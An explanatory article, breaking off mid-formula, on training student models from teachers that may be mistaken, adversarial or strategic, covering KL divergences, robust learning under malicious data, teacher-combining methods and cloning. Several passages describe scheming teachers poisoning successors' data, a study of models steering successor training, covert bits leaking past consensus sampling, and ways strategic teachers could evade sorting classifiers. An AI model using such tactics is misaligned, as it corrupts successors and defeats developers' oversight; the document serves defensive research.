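# Learning from a teacher that may be harmful: which distillation methods fail and which hold up

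## Teachers, students and the ways a teacher can be wrong

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on signals from another, the teacher. Anthropic's notice *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the usual case, in which a less capable model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions for customers. Redwood Research's AI safety essay *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* argues that imitation can cheaply recover most or all of a strong model's performance. The saving is especially large for abilities the strong model learned through reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for reward.

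A student that imitates well also picks up the teacher's faults. Anyone training a student on a teacher they do not fully trust therefore needs to know which of the teacher's signals the student can use, and what using them requires. This usually includes a trusted signal, meaning evidence about the true objective that does not come from the teacher, such as reward from the environment or verified examples.

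### Policies, returns and values

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning and can be explained with a very small problem from *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019). An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 2T + 1 cells and can only step left or right. The right end gives a reward of +1 and the left end a reward of −1. With T = 5, the corridor has eleven cells and each end is five steps from the start.

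A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. "Always step right" is a policy, and so is "toss a fair coin in every cell". The return of a policy is the total reward it collects. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a number γ between 0 and 1 once for every step before it. If the run stops at either end, always stepping right earns +1 without discounting and 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, with γ = 0.9.

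A value function, or critic, estimates the expected return from a given state under a given policy, so the same cell can have very different values under different policies. One step from the right end, the undiscounted value is +1 for an agent that always steps right and −1 for one that always steps left. For the coin-tosser it is 0.8, because one run in ten from that cell finishes at the left end.

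Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each token in its vocabulary.

Imitation learning means learning a policy from a demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrator may be a person or a program. In distillation, it is a model, which can provide the student with more information than its behaviour alone.

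### What a student can take from a teacher

The simplest training signal is sampled behaviour, such as the moves the teacher makes or the text it writes. The teacher produces all of the training data, and the student learns to imitate it. For language models, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it can be used with any teacher whose answers the developer can collect, including people.

Full action probabilities carry much more information than sampled text. At each point in a text, the student receives the teacher's probability for every token that could come next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of DeepSeek models, gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each position yields about 128,000 probabilities instead of the single token in sampled text. The developer needs access to those probabilities, and comparing them directly requires the two models to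 share a vocabulary. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, paired teachers and students from the same model family for this reason.

Distillation compares the teacher's and student's probabilities on text that either model can write. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes it and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for that text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) uses an on-policy version in which the teacher returns only the likelihood of each token the student chose. DeepSeek's engineers decided against this approach because single-token estimates are noisy and often make training unstable.

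Whether the teacher or the student generates the trajectories determines which states the student gets guidance on. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that a teacher that nearly always takes the same action visits few states, so a student that only watches it learns nothing about the rest. Across 1,000 random grid worlds, students that generated their own trajectories matched the teacher's performance in about a third as many steps as students that only watched the teacher. The difference may be small in language models. Piskorz and colleagues found that the best average accuracy over three reasoning tasks was 72% with on-policy training and 73% with off-policy training.

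A bad teacher can still harm a student that writes its own training text. Askin and colleagues compared teacher-written text, full distributions and teacher scoring, and concluded that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data. Traits can pass from teacher to student even through unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning.

When a teacher provides value estimates, the student still chooses its own actions, and the teacher's critic scores the state that each action leads to. Developers of language models use a similar signal when they have a model grade answers. According to Anthropic, accounts that it traced to DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made Claude a source of reward for another system's reinforcement learning.

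### Measuring how far apart two policies are

Copying a teacher's probabilities requires a measure of distance. Write p(a) for the teacher's probability of action a in some state, and q(a) for the student's. Cross-entropy measures how improbable the teacher's actions are, on average, under the student's policy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

KL divergence subtracts the part of this that comes from the teacher's own randomness, so it is zero when the two policies agree:

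KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

Suppose in some cell of the corridor the teacher steps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, while the student still steps each way with probability 0.5. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 0.693. The teacher's entropy accounts for 0.325 of that, and the KL divergence, KL(p‖q), is the remaining 0.368. The divergence in the opposite order, KL(q‖p), is 0.511.

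The order matters because the first distribution sets the weights. Forward KL puts the teacher first, so it penalises the student most for giving little probability to something the teacher often does. Reverse KL puts the student first, so it penalises the student most for often doing something the teacher almost never does. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a student minimising the reversed cross-entropy, −Σ q(a) log p(a), puts all of its probability on the teacher's most likely action instead of copying the teacher. In the example, that student would step right every time and score 0.105, lower than the 0.325 that an exact copy of the teacher scores.

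Developers tend to pair forward KL with teacher-written text and reverse KL with student-written text. This convention has some mathematical motivation, but either KL can be used with either kind of text when the full probabilities are available. The source of the text determines the situations in which the teacher and student are compared, and the direction of the KL determines how they are compared. When Piskorz and colleagues varied the two separately, along with the learning rate, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% with forward KL but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL.

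None of these formulas contains the reward, so every figure in the example stays the same if we swap left and right and the teacher steps left with probability 0.9. The student is 0.368 away from the teacher whether the teacher heads for +1 or −1. Policy cloning, meaning any training that moves the student's action probabilities towards the teacher's, closes that distance in both cases.

### Mistaken, harmful and strategic teachers

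A mistaken teacher pursues the right objective badly, or pursues a flawed version of it, without intending harm. Czarnecki and colleagues made one by flipping a competent teacher's most probable action in 25% of states. Students that copied this teacher in full levelled off at roughly 2 to 4 points of reward, while the original teacher earns about 7. A minority of wrong states can do this much damage because one bad move undoes several good ones. In the corridor, a single flipped cell between the start and the right end keeps an exact copy of the teacher from ever reaching that end, because the copy steps into the cell, steps back out, and repeats this forever.

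The mistakes of human teachers are more systematic. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), paid labellers compared summaries written by a language model. They were told to penalise inaccuracy but were told nothing about copying, and they could work fastest by picking whichever summary copied its source. So the model learned to copy. On one set of news articles, only 2.5% of its sentences were new, compared with 96.7% in the reference summaries. The training used 60,000 comparisons, and more would probably not have helped, because adding labels tends to cancel out random errors but not errors from a shortcut the labellers share.

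A harmful teacher is one whose behaviour lowers the reward that the student should earn, whatever the cause. In the extreme case, the adversarial teacher, it minimises that reward; in the corridor this is the policy that always steps left. (The phrase "adversarial distillation" usually means something else, namely training a student to resist perturbed inputs with the help of a robust teacher, as in the work of Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, while Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* uses it for the unauthorised copying of American models.)

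The same OpenAI project produced a policy of this kind by accident when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would normally have led to incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, a term that governs how far the model drifts from its original language. The model kept writing natural English while training pushed it towards whatever the labellers rated lowest, which was sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". There is no sign that anyone used the model as a teacher, but anyone who had could not have detected the problem by looking for incoherent text.

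If a teacher is known to be adversarial, the student could try doing the opposite of what it recommends. This solves the corridor, which has only two actions, but it helps very little with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, because ruling out the worst token leaves 127,999 others.

A strategic teacher is harmful and also chooses its teaching signals for their effect on the student. It may behave well wherever a developer is likely to look. Redwood Research suggests that a scheming teacher, one that secretly works against its developers, might poison the training data by means less direct than bad actions. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a risk taxonomy for use in testing models, lists data poisoning under attempts to influence successor systems.

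Hao and Ho (2026) give a concrete but artificial example in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to when a model uses it: its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The statements expressed no wishes or intentions. Each fine-tuned model then chose the training mix for a successor. The mix started with six such self-descriptions in equal shares, and the model could leave it unchanged or raise one description to half of the total. The models raised the description they had learned in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on the description.

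This falls well short of a fully strategic teacher. The models answered hypothetical multiple-choice questions and did not affect any real training run, and the successor's task objective stayed the same whatever they chose. Unmodified models also changed the mix in 67% of responses, even though they had no installed self-description to favour. In another scenario, they left the successor under the operator's instructions 96% of the time. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a model can acquire a preference about its successors from training data in which nobody put one.

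### Where the problem arises today

A developer's own models are now teachers on a large scale. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then merged more than ten of them into one student by on-policy distillation. This step entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage in the company's earlier procedure. The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one for each specialist:

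L(θ) = Σ wᵢ KL(π_θ‖π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ is the student's policy, π_Eᵢ is specialist i's policy, and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) places MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 in the same line of work. A developer in this position can inspect everything about the teachers, but if one specialist has learned to exploit a badly specified reward, training on this loss also moves the student towards that behaviour.

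People still act as teachers too. Developers hire contractors to write example answers and rank outputs, and the summarisation project shows how a hurried labeller's habits can end up in a model.

A developer knows least about a teacher that belongs to someone else. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named those companies and three others in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also describes the use of American models' output to train Chinese ones.

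Whether or not their distillation is legal, these students are learning from a teacher whose owner does not want them to. Anthropic is developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers. For an unauthorised student, Claude would then be close to a strategic teacher, although the company would choose the strategy, not the model. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the distillers run quality checks on the outputs they collect to detect such countermeasures, so they appear to expect them.

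## Deciding how much of the teaching has to be trusted

In the corridor, a teacher that always steps right is the best possible teacher if the reward is at the right end and the worst possible if it is at the left. A developer who sees only the teacher's moves cannot tell which it is, however many they see. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

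### What one teacher's behaviour can reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its mistakes. An observer sees the resulting policy, p(R), and wants to know R. For every planner p there is also a negative planner, −p, which reverses the sign of any reward function before planning, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p always finds the best policy, −p always finds the worst. Giving the negative planner the negative reward cancels both changes:

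(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A competent agent with reward R takes the same action in every state as an agent that always chooses the worst action under −R. This is true in every environment, so we can't tell which one the teacher is by testing it in more environments.

Preferring simple explanations, as learning theory often does to get around results like this, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, and going from (p, R) to (−p, −R) adds only two minus signs. An observer could choose a programming language that makes the right pair shorter, but would need to know the right pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add a "normative assumption", which is an assumption about the reward or the planner that does not come from behaviour. They point out that people must share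 some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what other people want.

A developer usually knows something about the reward already, and one trusted observation of it at either end of the corridor determines the sign. The observation has to come from outside the teacher, because a language model's description of its own aims is also output and has the same ambiguity.

Doing the opposite of an adversarial teacher solves the corridor, but only if the teacher is consistently wrong. If the teacher picks the wrong action in a random fraction q of states, copying it is right in a fraction 1 − q of states and reversing it is right in a fraction q. At q = 1/2, neither is better than choosing at random.

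Even when a harmful teacher is consistent, avoiding the actions it picks helps little if there are ten or more to choose from. If one of ten actions is right and the teacher always picks the worst, a random choice among the other nine is right one time in nine instead of one in ten. If the task needs five right choices in a row, the chance of success rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 59,049. Seeing the teacher's full action probabilities could help more, because a teacher that ranked all ten actions in exact reverse order would reveal the right order. A strategic teacher can prevent this by always ranking the worst action first and shuffling the other nine.

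### A small share of malicious examples

More often a developer has many examples and expects most of them to be sound. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li worked out how many bad examples a learner can tolerate. Their learner receives examples labeled yes or no. In distillation, a yes could mean "this action is right in this situation". An adversary supplies each example with probability β and can make it anything. Otherwise the example is honest. The adversary knows the true rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

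To guarantee an error rate below e, the malicious share β has to be below e/(1 + e). For an error rate of 5% the limit is about 4.8%, and for 10% it is about 9.1%.

The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same data. Take e = 5% and four situations: u, v, w and x. The right label is always yes for v and always no for x. In world one it is yes for u and no for w, and in world two it is the other way round. Consider the examples labelled yes:

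- In world one, 100 honest examples consist of 95 copies of v and 5 of u. The adversary adds 5 false copies of w.
- In world two, 100 honest examples consist of 95 copies of v and 5 of w. The adversary adds 5 false copies of u.

In both worlds, the learner receives the same examples labelled "yes": 95 copies of v, 5 of u and 5 of w. The examples labelled "no" are also the same in both worlds, with x in place of v. Five of the 105 examples with each label are malicious, or 4.8%. Whatever labels the learner chooses for u and w, at least one is wrong in at least one world. The mislabelled situation makes up 5% of the honest examples with its true label. More data or computing power doesn't help, because new examples arrive in the same proportions in both worlds and the learner can't tell which world it is in.

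Random mistakes are much easier to handle. Some learners can cope with error rates close to one half if the errors are only random label flips. The malicious adversary does far more damage because it chooses the situations where the errors fall. Habits that human labellers share, like the preference for copied sentences in OpenAI's summarisation project, also concentrate errors in particular situations.

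The limit is tighter when a teacher only shows examples of what is right. For rules that require several conditions out of n to hold at once, Kearns and Li prove that a learner with only positive examples can tolerate malicious errors in less than e/(n − 1) of them, where e is the target error rate. With 21 possible conditions and a 5% target, that is 0.25%. Demonstrations and model answers often provide only positive examples, since few teachers also supply labelled examples of what not to do.

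A student can do better by randomising some of its answers. In the two worlds above, a student that answers u and w with a coin toss is wrong half the time on 5% of cases, so its error is 2.5% instead of 5%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that randomised answers halve the achievable error in general, and gives an algorithm that reaches this limit with a reasonable amount of data. The paper also covers a stronger adversary, called "nasty" in this literature, which sees the clean dataset before choosing which examples to replace. This adversary is closer to a strategic teacher because it can remove the few examples that would have corrected a false belief.

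| What the adversary can do | Student's answers | Limit for 1% error | Limit for 5% error | Limit for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill places that fall to it at random | Fixed | 0.99% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Fill places that fall to it at random | Randomised | 2.0% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Choose which examples to replace | Fixed | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Choose which examples to replace | Randomised | 0.67% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
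| Choose which examples to replace, when the student knows how often each situation occurs | Randomised | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The percentages in the last three columns are shares of malicious examples, calculated from the formulas of Kearns and Li and of Blanc. The last row matters in practice because the student can reach its percentages without extra answers. Blanc shows that a trusted sample of unlabeled situations is enough, and a developer can often collect real user prompts more cheaply than verified answers to them.

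Two things limit what a developer can conclude from these figures. The error rate measures how often the student is wrong but not how serious each mistake is. The adversary picks the situations, and one wrong cell is enough to keep a student from reaching the end of the corridor. The figures also depend on an assumed upper limit on the malicious share. A developer can sometimes justify such a limit for a large pool of separate contributors. If one teacher wrote all the data, the limit is a guess about how often that teacher cheats.

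### When most of the examples are bad

When half or more of the data is bad, no method can be sure of finding the right answer from the data alone. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why this is true when exactly half is bad. The bad data can be a copy of the good data, shifted by a large amount, and then nothing in the data shows which half is real.

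They propose two weaker goals that remain possible. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. In semi-verified learning, the developer also has a few examples known to be good and uses them to choose among the answers. The methods need a lower limit on the honest share of the data, α, and assume nothing about the rest. Bad data that resembles the good data can shift the answer only slightly, while other bad data forms a separate cluster.

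Suppose 1,000 contributors each answer the same 10,000 two-choice questions, and 300 of them are honest and always correct. The other 700 collude. If they all submit the same false set of answers, it has more than twice the support of the true set, so choosing the most popular set gives the wrong result. They can also split up, with 300 submitting one false set, 300 submitting another and 100 answering at random. Then three sets have 300 supporters each, and counting supporters can't identify the true one.

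The developer can still narrow the choice to a list of at most three sets of answers, one of which is the true set. This is because each candidate needs at least 300 supporters, and 1,000 contributors can form at most three separate groups of that size. Suppose each false set differs from the truth on half the questions. One verified answer to a random question then rules out a given false set with probability 1/2. After eight verified answers, the chance that either false set remains is at most 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%, so eight are almost always enough to recover all 10,000 answers. In general, Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified answers needed to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length.

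The colluders do best by differing from the truth on very few questions. If B and C are each wrong on only 1% of them, the developer needs more than 500 random checks for the same confidence, and those 100 wrong answers may be the ones that matter most. The developer can avoid needing so many checks by choosing which questions to verify. Since the list shows where the candidates disagree, it takes at most two well-chosen questions to pick one out of three, however small the differences are. A verified set assembled before the candidates are known does not have this advantage.

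Real data is noisier than this, and the candidates are less exact. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study the standard test problem of finding the centre of a bell-shaped cloud of points in many dimensions when only a share α of the points belongs to the cloud. With a list of about 1/α candidates, the best one is off by roughly √log(1/α) standard deviations, and no algorithm can avoid errors of this order with a list of moderate length. They prove that a longer list, of about exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) candidates, leaving out constants, can reach any desired error ε. If 30% of the data is honest, this comes to about 330 candidates for an error of half a standard deviation and about 10⁶³ for a tenth. The number of trusted points needed grows much more slowly, from about 23 in the first case to 14,500 in the second by the same formulas.

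The honest share can be much smaller if each contributor answers several questions. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) considers contributors who each rate r items as true or false, where the honest ones are wrong on each item with probability p. A few verified values are enough to recover nearly all the others if the honest share is above 1/(2 − 2p)^r. If honest contributors make no mistakes, the limit is one half with one item each and 1 in 1,024 with ten. With ten items each and a 10% error rate, it is about 1 in 357. The limit falls because ten ratings have 1,024 possible patterns, and colluders have to make all of them equally common to hide the true one. Below the limit they can do this, and the dataset then contains no information. Recovery also requires the number of contributors to exceed the number of items raised to the power r. For 100 items and r = 10, that is more than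 10²⁰ contributors, so the result is more useful for understanding what is possible in principle than what a developer could do.

Meister and Valiant also give an example in which the sign problem recurs. Suppose the ratings show that the two items in every pair have the same value. Then the items are either all true or all false, and verifying one of them is enough to determine which.

A developer who can question the crowd has a more practical option. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) assumes that most workers may be malicious and may collude, so majority voting can mislead the developer. In the simplest case, 20% of workers are honest and never wrong. If more than 80% of the crowd agree on an answer, at least one honest worker must be among them, so the answer is right. Otherwise, the developer asks a trusted source for the answer and removes everyone who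 was wrong. This removes at least 20% of the crowd but no honest workers, so the honest share rises to at least 25%. Two more such rounds raise it to at least a third and then at least a half.

Malicious workers have to answer correctly or be removed. Zeng and Shen extend the idea to honest workers who make some mistakes, but when only 20% of workers are honest, their guarantee requires an error rate below 1.25%. The number of trusted answers does not grow with the size of the dataset. The method cannot catch workers who are wrong only in situations that never come up in training.

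### Sorting mixed demonstrations

The results so far mostly concern labels and averages. Other methods deal with demonstrations, which are sequences of decisions, and try to separate good demonstrations from bad ones. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) does this without any trusted examples, by looking for demonstrations that agree with each other.

The method starts by describing the task with features fᵢ(s, a), which are numerical properties of taking action a in state s. The student's policy has to have the same average features as the demonstrations. Many policies satisfy this, and the method takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that still fits. That policy has the form

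π(a|s) = exp(Σ λᵢ fᵢ(s, a)) / z(s)

where the λᵢ are weights found in training and z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Next, each demonstration d gets a weight w_d between 0 and 1, and the weights have to add up to M, the number of demonstrations that the developer is prepared to trust. The method then chooses the weights that make the entropy of the fitted policy as low as possible:

min over w, max over π, of H(π, w)

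The inner step fits the most random policy that matches the weighted demonstrations. The outer step moves weight away from demonstrations that make this policy more random, on the theory that a demonstration makes the policy more random when it contradicts the others.

In an example with one state, two demonstrations step right, one steps left, and M = 2. Equal weights give a policy that steps right two times in three, with an entropy of 0.64. Putting all the weight on the two that step right gives an entropy of zero, so the method drops the one that steps left. If two demonstrations step left and one steps right, the method drops the one that steps right instead. It selects the largest group that agrees, whether or not that group is honest.

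The experiments are consistent with this. Given two correct demonstrations and one adversarial one on a 5 × 5 grid, the method gave the adversarial one zero weight and learned a policy that was 83% accurate. Given two correct demonstrations and three random ones, it gave the random ones zero weight and reached 92% accuracy. The method can reject random demonstrations even when they are in the majority because they do not agree with each other. Two correct demonstrations alone gave 100% accuracy, but they followed different routes, whereas the other tests used the same correct route twice. The lower scores may therefore come from less varied demonstrations.

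Hussein and colleagues made adversarial demonstrations for two standard control tasks, Mountain-Car and Acrobot, by changing the expert's actions. In Mountain-Car, for instance, they swapped the two actions. Their method maintained its performance while ordinary cloning got worse. When adversarial demonstrations outnumbered correct ones, every method they tested performed close to random.

*Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) avoids the need for an honest majority by starting from demonstrations guaranteed to be clean. The method also tries to save the good parts of bad demonstrations. It cuts each demonstration into two or three parts, then measures how often each part and the clean set visit the same states with the same actions, and how far apart their paths run. A classifier uses these two measures to accept or reject the part. The method still accepts a rejected part if it earned nearly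 as much reward as the clean version, which keeps unfamiliar but good ways of doing the task. The student then learns a separate policy, called an option, for each stage of the task and runs them one after another.

Dasgupta tested this on LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, with 30%, 60% or 90% of the demonstrations altered. Altering 30% hardly harmed ordinary cloning. At 60% and 90%, its median reward fell in most tests, to as low as −549, while the repaired policies scored between 261 and 277 in the tests with two parts.

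The clean set seems to account for most of what looks like a complete recovery. In 12 of the 27 attack settings, the method rejected both parts of the altered demonstrations, and the final reward was exactly 268.76 each time, which suggests that the student had learned from the clean set alone. In the six settings where the method kept one part and rejected the other, the reward was between 261 and 277, so the kept parts made little difference. In the remaining nine, the attack had done no harm. A developer with a clean set this good could have trained on it alone. The repair would be more useful where the clean set is too small to teach the whole task, but these experiments do not test that.

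Bad teachers gain nothing by coordinating here, because the method compares each part of a demonstration with the clean set, not with other demonstrations. Knowing how the classifier works would help them, though. The classifier was right about 70% of the time on partial demonstrations, and Dasgupta expects a capable adversary to learn to design attacks that get past it. For example, a few wrong actions at critical moments hardly change the path.

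### Combining several teachers

A developer with several models to learn from can combine their policies instead of sorting their examples. The obvious way is to take a fixed average, but *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) warns that this average can be quite bad even if only one teacher is bad. The result also depends on which KL divergence the student minimises. If the student minimises a weighted sum of forward KL divergences, it learns the weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. With reverse KL, as in the loss that DeepSeek used to merge its specialists, the student raises each teacher's probabilities to the power of that teacher's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

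Suppose three equally weighted teachers score the same state. Two sound ones give the right action a probability of 0.9, and a harmful one gives it 0.001. The ordinary average gives the right action 60%, but the product gives it only 30%, because one teacher's near-zero probability works almost as a veto. Two sound teachers out of three are then not enough. A sound teacher can block a harmful action in the same way, but an adversarial teacher will use more extreme probabilities than a sound one.

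Cheng and colleagues replace the fixed average with a choice that depends on the state. Their algorithm, MAMBA, estimates how well each teacher would do from each state. The student acts for a random number of steps, then one of the teachers takes over and finishes the run, and the student records the reward. For each state s, the student's benchmark is the best of the K teachers' values:

f(s) = max(V¹(s), …, Vᴷ(s))

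The student learns to take the action with the best combination of immediate reward and f at the next state. With exact values, its policy is at least as good as every teacher in every state, and it can be better than all of them because different teachers may be good at different stages.

This requires only one sound teacher, whatever the number of harmful ones. Harmful teachers gain nothing by agreeing with each other, because the method chooses between teachers using the environment's reward, which is trusted. In the corridor, the adversarial teacher has a value of −1 in every cell, so it does not affect the maximum. The experiments used weak teachers, not adversarial ones. A strategic teacher can get around the method by performing well when it takes over from states that the student could not handle alone, which makes those states look attractive.

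The maximum also gives no protection when every teacher is bad. The clearest example is the simpler rule of imitating the best teacher in each state, which *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) calls max-following. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that a student following this rule will copy the best of a poor set of teachers even where its own policy is better. Adding the student's current policy to the set fixes this.

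MAMBA needs a reward that the developer can measure, and for much of what language models write there is none. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use agreement between models in its place. The developer has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a limit of R rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an output.
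2. Ask all k models how probable that output is for them, and sort the answers.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest answers divided by the average of all k.

If no round ends in acceptance, the algorithm returns nothing.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. One model is harmful and writes an output to which it gives a probability of 0.3, while the two safe models give it 0.0001 each. The average of the two lowest probabilities is 0.0001 and the average of all three is about 0.1, so the algorithm accepts the output about one time in a thousand. If two of the models are harmful and both give the output 0.3, the algorithm accepts it 75% of the time.

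Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. The proof doesn't depend on a definition of "unsafe", and it covers outputs whose harm nobody could detect by reading them, such as a hidden message or a concealed flaw in a program. It holds even if most of the models are unsafe, as long as s is not set too high. To get a planted behaviour past the algorithm, an attacker would have to plant it in more than k − s models.

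However, the algorithm often returns nothing. The chance of this is (1 − Z)^R, where Z measures the overlap between the models. Z is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give an output, summed over all outputs. With Z = 0.2 and R = 10, the chance of no answer is 11%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that the protection weakens sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes a version that identifies and excludes suspect models. That version assumes that there are more safe models than unsafe ones.

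Models can also agree on something harmful without any coordination. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many models from different developers. Teachers that share a base model or training data are likely to share even more faults, so ten specialists from one developer should not count as ten independent teachers.

Training a student on the accepted outputs raises a further problem because the guarantee applies to each output separately. Each output can leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, or about 3.5 bits for R = 10. Over a million training examples, that adds up to as much as 3.5 million bits, or more than 400 kilobytes, so the guarantee alone does little to rule out a hidden influence spread thinly across the training set.

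## What happens when the student copies the teacher's actions

After choosing a teacher, a developer usually clones its policy. *Policy Distillation* (2015) introduced this method for networks trained by reinforcement learning. A student could be up to 15 times smaller than its teacher without performing worse, and one student could learn from several specialists and outperform them. Those teachers were good at their tasks, but cloning copies a harmful teacher's actions just as well.

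### One update rule for many methods

There are many versions of cloning, and Czarnecki and colleagues showed that a single update rule covers them. As before, p is the teacher's probability for an action and q is the student's. Some policy acts in the environment and produces runs. Training then moves the student's parameters in the direction opposite to

Σₜ [ ∇ℓₜ − R̂ₜ ∇log q(aₜ|sₜ) ]

averaged over the runs, where ∇ is the slope with respect to those parameters. A method has to specify three things:

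- who takes the actions, the teacher or the student
- the per-step loss ℓₜ, which measures how far the student is from the teacher in state sₜ
- the reward term R̂ₜ, which adds up some reward from step t to the end of the run.

The loss changes how the student acts in its current state. The reward term makes an action more probable if what followed it scored well, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the five methods below, the reward is either absent or calculated from the student's and teacher's probabilities, so none of them uses evidence about the true objective.

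In teacher-driven distillation, the teacher acts and the student minimises the cross-entropy H(p, q) in the states the teacher visits. On-policy distillation uses the same loss, but the student acts. Neither method has a reward term.

Entropy-regularised distillation has only a reward term. The student's reward for each action is log p(a|s), the log of the teacher's probability of taking that action, so the student learns by trial and error to produce runs that are probable under the teacher. This is noisy because the student learns about only one action each time it visits a state. When Czarnecki and colleagues added useless actions to their grid worlds, increasing the number from four to about 4,000, this method slowed drastically, while ordinary distillation still worked well.

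The expected version fixes this by calculating the current step exactly, without changing the objective. Its loss is the reversed cross-entropy H(q, p), which sums over all the actions, and the reward term covers only the later steps. Czarnecki and colleagues found this version the most reliable of the methods in which the student acts.

N-distill uses the on-policy distillation loss, H(p, q), and adds a reward equal to −H(p, q) at the next state. This rewards the student for moving to states where it agrees with the teacher.

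A two-step task shows how much these choices matter. The teacher first goes to room X or room Y with equal probability. In X it always takes the same harmful action, and in Y it picks evenly between two good actions. The run then ends, so half of the teacher's runs are harmful. The last column gives the share of harmful runs for a fully trained student, calculated from the definitions.

| Method | Who acts | Per-step loss | Reward for each action | Harmful runs |
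|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-driven distillation | Teacher | H(p, q) | None | 50% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | H(p, q) | None | 50% |
| Entropy-regularised distillation | Student | None | log p(a\|s) | 100% |
| Expected entropy-regularised distillation | Student | H(q, p) | −H(q, p) at the next state | 100% |
| N-distill | Student | H(p, q) | −H(p, q) at the next state | 66% |

Both entropy-regularised methods train the student to produce the single most probable run. Under the teacher, the run through X has probability 1/2 and each of the two runs through Y has probability 1/4, so the student always goes to X. N-distill also favours X, because cross-entropy can't fall below the teacher's entropy, which is zero in X and 0.693 in Y. The student therefore lowers its total by going to X more often than the teacher does. If a teacher's harmful behaviour is consistent and its good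 behaviour is varied, the student ends up more harmful than the teacher.

Scoring whole runs also favours short ones, because every step at which the teacher is uncertain adds a penalty. Suppose that the teacher steps left with probability 0.6 in every cell of the eleven-cell corridor. For a student three steps from the right end, the total penalty is 3 × 0.916 = 2.75 for going right and 7 × 0.511 = 3.58 for going left. An entropy-regularised student will therefore go right, against the teacher's preference. That choice is lucky, because a harmful way of ending the run early would have the same advantage.

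When a student changes its policy, it also changes which states it will visit. The plain on-policy distillation update ignores this effect. The reward terms in N-distill and in the expected version correct that flaw. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) notes that developers of language models usually ignore the effect too, because doing so makes the updates much less noisy.

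Restoring the missing term can do real damage, as Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, found for the KL divergence between complete texts. They prove that the full update is equivalent to copying a distorted teacher, whose probability for each token v is proportional to

p(v) · exp(−KL after v)

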